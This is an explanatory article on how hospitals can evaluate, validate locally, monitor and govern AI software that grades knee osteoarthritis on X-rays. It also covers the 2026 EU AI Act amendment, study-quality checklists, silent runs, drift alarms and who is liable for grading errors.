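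The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made the change. Its preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Under Article 111 of the Act, the high-risk duties apply to products already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarified who qualifies for this exemption. A knee grader on sale before August 2028 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly.

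The rules may change again. The law firm Taylor Wessing points to a European Commission proposal of December 2025 that would make the medical device rules the main framework for such products. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime, so knee graders remain regulated despite the delay.

Two parts of the amendment matter to hospitals sooner. The Act used to require organisations that use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now requires them only to take measures to support that understanding. The amendment also gives organisations that use high-risk systems a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. Until now, only the providers of these systems had one. A hospital could rely on it to compare a grader's errors across ethnic groups, but only where this is strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

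### Using checklists to read the published studies

Before a hospital tests a product, it can judge the studies behind it. TRIPOD+AI (2024) and STARD-AI (2025) list what researchers should report. Readers can use PROBAST+AI (2025) to rate how likely a study's design is to have biased its results and how well the study fits their own question.

| Tool | Type of study | Problems it would expose in KL grading |
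|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Development or testing of a prediction model | No statement on whether a patient's two knees stayed on one side of the split; no results by sex or ethnicity |
| STARD-AI | Comparison of an AI test with a reference standard | Films dropped before scoring; unclear rules for settling the reference grade; cut-offs chosen after seeing the test results |
| PROBAST+AI | Prediction models, rated by the reader | Samples of clear-cut cases; the best of many models picked on the test set; volunteers standing in for clinic patients |

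A completely reported result can still be unsound. The team that tested KL-FuseNet in Guangzhou reported discarding the 867 films on which its readers disagreed. That disclosure satisfies the STARD-AI item, but the reported accuracy would still overstate how well the model grades films from ordinary patients. PROBAST+AI is the tool for judging the effect of that choice.

Gillani and colleagues used PROBAST+AI to assess 33 studies of networks that forecast whether a knee will get worse. They rated the risk of bias in the analysis as high or unclear for 76% of the studies. Most studies did well on selecting participants and assessing outcomes, which is unsurprising because nearly all of them used data that OAI had collected with careful procedures.

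### Checking the software on local films

Testing grading software on a hospital's own films gives the best evidence of how it will perform there. The staff should take consecutive films, including the difficult ones, and have two local readers grade them without seeing the software's output. A third reader should settle disagreements, and the disputed films should stay in the test set.

The number of films determines how much the result means. The 95% margin of error on an accuracy p measured on n knees is:

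Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the software matches the local grade on 70% of 200 knees, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200), or about ±6 percentage points. With 1,000 knees it is about ±3. The margin for a single grade is much wider because only some of the knees have that grade. The table assumes that 14% of the films are grade 3, as in MediAI-OA's test set, and that the software recognises 75% of them.

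| Knees | Margin on 70% exact accuracy | Grade 3 knees | Margin on 75% sensitivity at grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.4 points | 28 | 16 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 140 | 7 points |
| 2,000 | 2.0 points | 280 | 5 points |

A hospital that tested the software on 200 knees could not tell whether it recognises 60% or 90% of the knees that qualify for surgery. To estimate sensitivity at grade 3 more precisely with less work, readers can grade extra films that probably show grade 3, such as those of patients referred to a surgeon. Staff must then leave the extra films out when they calculate overall accuracy.

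The formula also assumes that errors on different knees are independent. If a hospital uses both knees of 500 patients and the errors in a pair have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 knees are equivalent to about 770 independent ones. Using only one knee per patient avoids the problem.

The hospital should set its pass mark before anyone sees the results. Suppose it wants to be reasonably sure that exact accuracy is above 65%. A result of 70% on 200 knees fails, because the 95% confidence interval extends down to 64%. The same result on 1,000 knees passes, because the interval extends down only to 67%. The pass mark should also allow for errors in the local readers' grades, which limit how high any software can score.

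Testing on old films can't reveal every problem, so the next step is a silent run. For several weeks, the software grades each new film and stores the result, but nobody treating patients sees it. This tests the whole chain from the X-ray room to the report. Staff may find that the archive sends side views to the software, that left and right are swapped for one machine, or that a tenth of films come back without a grade. Doctors write their reports without seeing the software's grades, so the reports provide a fair comparison. Many routine reports describe osteoarthritis in words and give no KL grade, so a reader may have to grade a sample afterwards.

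The Copenhagen hospital had validated its software on outside data, but the software was still wrong about its first patient. A silent run, with the software's grades hidden from doctors, would have let the team count such errors first. Silent runs also raise an ethical question, because the software will sometimes be right when the doctor was wrong. A sensible rule is that each week a senior reader not involved in the patient's care reviews every disagreement of two grades or more and corrects the report if necessary.

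### Monitoring after launch

Once doctors see the software's output, their grades no longer provide an independent check. Most films are graded only once, so the hospital has to watch for indirect signs of a problem. It can track the share of knees at each grade, the share of films the software rejects, the software's average stated probability, and how often doctors change its grade, and compare these with the normal values from the silent run. Staff should track each X-ray machine separately, because the hospital's average can hide a fault in one machine.

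Suppose that 20% of knees normally get grade 3 or higher and the hospital grades 400 knees a week. The weekly share then varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With an alarm set at three standard deviations, a week below 14% or above 26% triggers a review. A fault that raised the share to 25% would usually go unnoticed in a single week. Over four weeks, or 1,600 knees, the standard deviation falls to 1 point and the upper limit to 23%, so the alarm would very probably sound. Checking ten figures every week would produce one or two false alarms a year, so someone should first look at the films when an alarm sounds.

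A stable mix of grades doesn't prove that the grades are right. If the software starts grading some grade 2 knees as 3 and the same number of grade 3 knees as 2, the share of each grade stays the same. A fall in the rate at which doctors change its grades is also ambiguous, because the software may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking.

A better measure is to hide the software's grade on a random one film in twenty until the doctor has entered her own. At 400 knees a week, this gives about 1,000 unassisted grades a year. If agreement on those films falls below its level in the silent run, something has changed in the software, the films or the doctors. If doctors agree with the software far more often when they can see its grade first, they are probably relying on it. According to RSNA, the radiologist John Carrino also recommends governance to monitor drift and training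 for staff in using such tools properly.

Before launch, the hospital should decide which events will make it switch the software off and who may do so without asking permission. Some events justify an immediate pause, such as swapped left and right knees, grades for artificial joints appearing in reports, or a new version that nobody has checked. Others, such as an alarm about the mix of grades, justify a pause only if a reader's check of recent films confirms the problem. After a pause, staff have to find the affected patients, which they can do only if the system has stored the software's grade, the software's version number and the doctor's final grade for every film.

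When a clinic installs a new X-ray machine, the network should be tested on new films, because the stored ones don't show how the network handles that machine's images. The simplest test is another silent run on that machine alone. Staff should also confirm that the machine's files record the correct pixel size, since an error there would change every joint-space measurement.

When the software is updated, the hospital can rerun its stored test films. Readers need to look only at the films whose grade has changed, because the others can't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the new version changes 80 grades out of 1,000. Readers who don't know which version gave which grade find that 45 changes corrected an error, 25 introduced one, and 10 replaced one wrong grade with another. The new version therefore grades 20 more knees correctly, a gain of 2 percentage points. But if most of the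 25 new errors turned a grade 3 into a grade 2, the hospital may still prefer the old version.

Local fine-tuning and new cut-offs considerably raised KL-FuseNet's accuracy in Guangzhou, but a hospital that alters a commercial product in this way is no longer using the version the regulator assessed. It should take its results to the manufacturer instead.

### Who answers for an error

The intended use of all four US products leaves the decision with the professional, so a doctor who signs a report with a wrong grade can't expect to pass responsibility to the software, even if she only accepted the grade it suggested. That is fair only if the hospital gives her the time and the means to disagree. A hospital that fills in the grade automatically and expects a report every minute shares the blame for the errors she misses.

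The manufacturer is responsible for the device as labelled. The FDA's letter to CRESCOM lists the company's duties, which include truthful labelling, a quality system, and reporting harm linked to the device. These harm reports will probably miss most grading errors, because US rules focus on deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either. A patient whose insurer refuses an operation because of a wrong grade 2 may also never learn that software was involved. A hospital could help by stating in each X-ray report that software assisted the grading, and by having a reader regrade the X-ray without it whenever an insurer refuses a claim because of the grade.

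The FDA also notes that it does not evaluate contract liability warranties, so the hospital has to settle much of the rest in the purchase contract. The contract should require the manufacturer to announce each new version in advance, keep the old one available while the hospital checks the new one, and tell the hospital about errors that other customers have reported.
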